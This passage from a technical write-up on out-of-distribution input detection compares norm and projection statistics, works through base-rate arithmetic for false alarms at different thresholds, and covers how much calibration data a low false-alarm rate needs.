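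| Change in unusual inputs | Projection alone | Remainder alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection higher by 3 standard deviations | 85% | 5% | 77% |
| Both higher by 2.12 standard deviations | 56% | 56% | 77% |

Combining the norm and direction measurements works slightly worse when only one of them changes and considerably better when both do. The full norm needs its own test, because in 1,000 dimensions a shift of 3 along one direction hardly changes it. A projection onto a random direction is a useful control.

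The test should report results separately for each kind of unusual input, such as noise, unfamiliar subjects and known triggers. It should also measure how much adding the norm improves a good existing detector, as Li and colleagues did for hidden states. For a language model, that detector could use the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, which the model produces in the same computation.

### False alarms when unusual inputs are rare

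Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when unusual inputs are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unusual inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, and 1 input in 1,000 is unusual. Among 100,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 unusual ones but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are correct.

The share of correct alarms depends mostly on the false-alarm rate:

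| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

The table assumes that the detector still catches 95% of unusual inputs at every false-alarm rate. In practice, a stricter threshold catches fewer.

FPR95 is measured at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The best result on NINCO among the 44 models is an FPR95 of 18.4%, so the detector catches 81.6% of the OOD images at that rate. If 1 in 1,000 images were OOD, about 1.6% of its alarms would be correct.

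Such a detector can still help to decide which inputs to examine first. A flagged input with a 1.9% chance of being unusual is about 19 times as likely to be unusual as a random input. A person could review a sample of the flagged inputs, or a slower and more accurate method could check them all. Automatically rejecting every flagged input would block about 53 ordinary inputs for every unusual one.

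Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% also requires more calibration data. Among 1,000 ordinary inputs, only one on average would exceed the right threshold, so the estimated threshold would depend almost entirely on that one input. With 100,000 inputs, about 100 would exceed it, and the false-alarm rate would usually be between about 0.08% and 0.12%.
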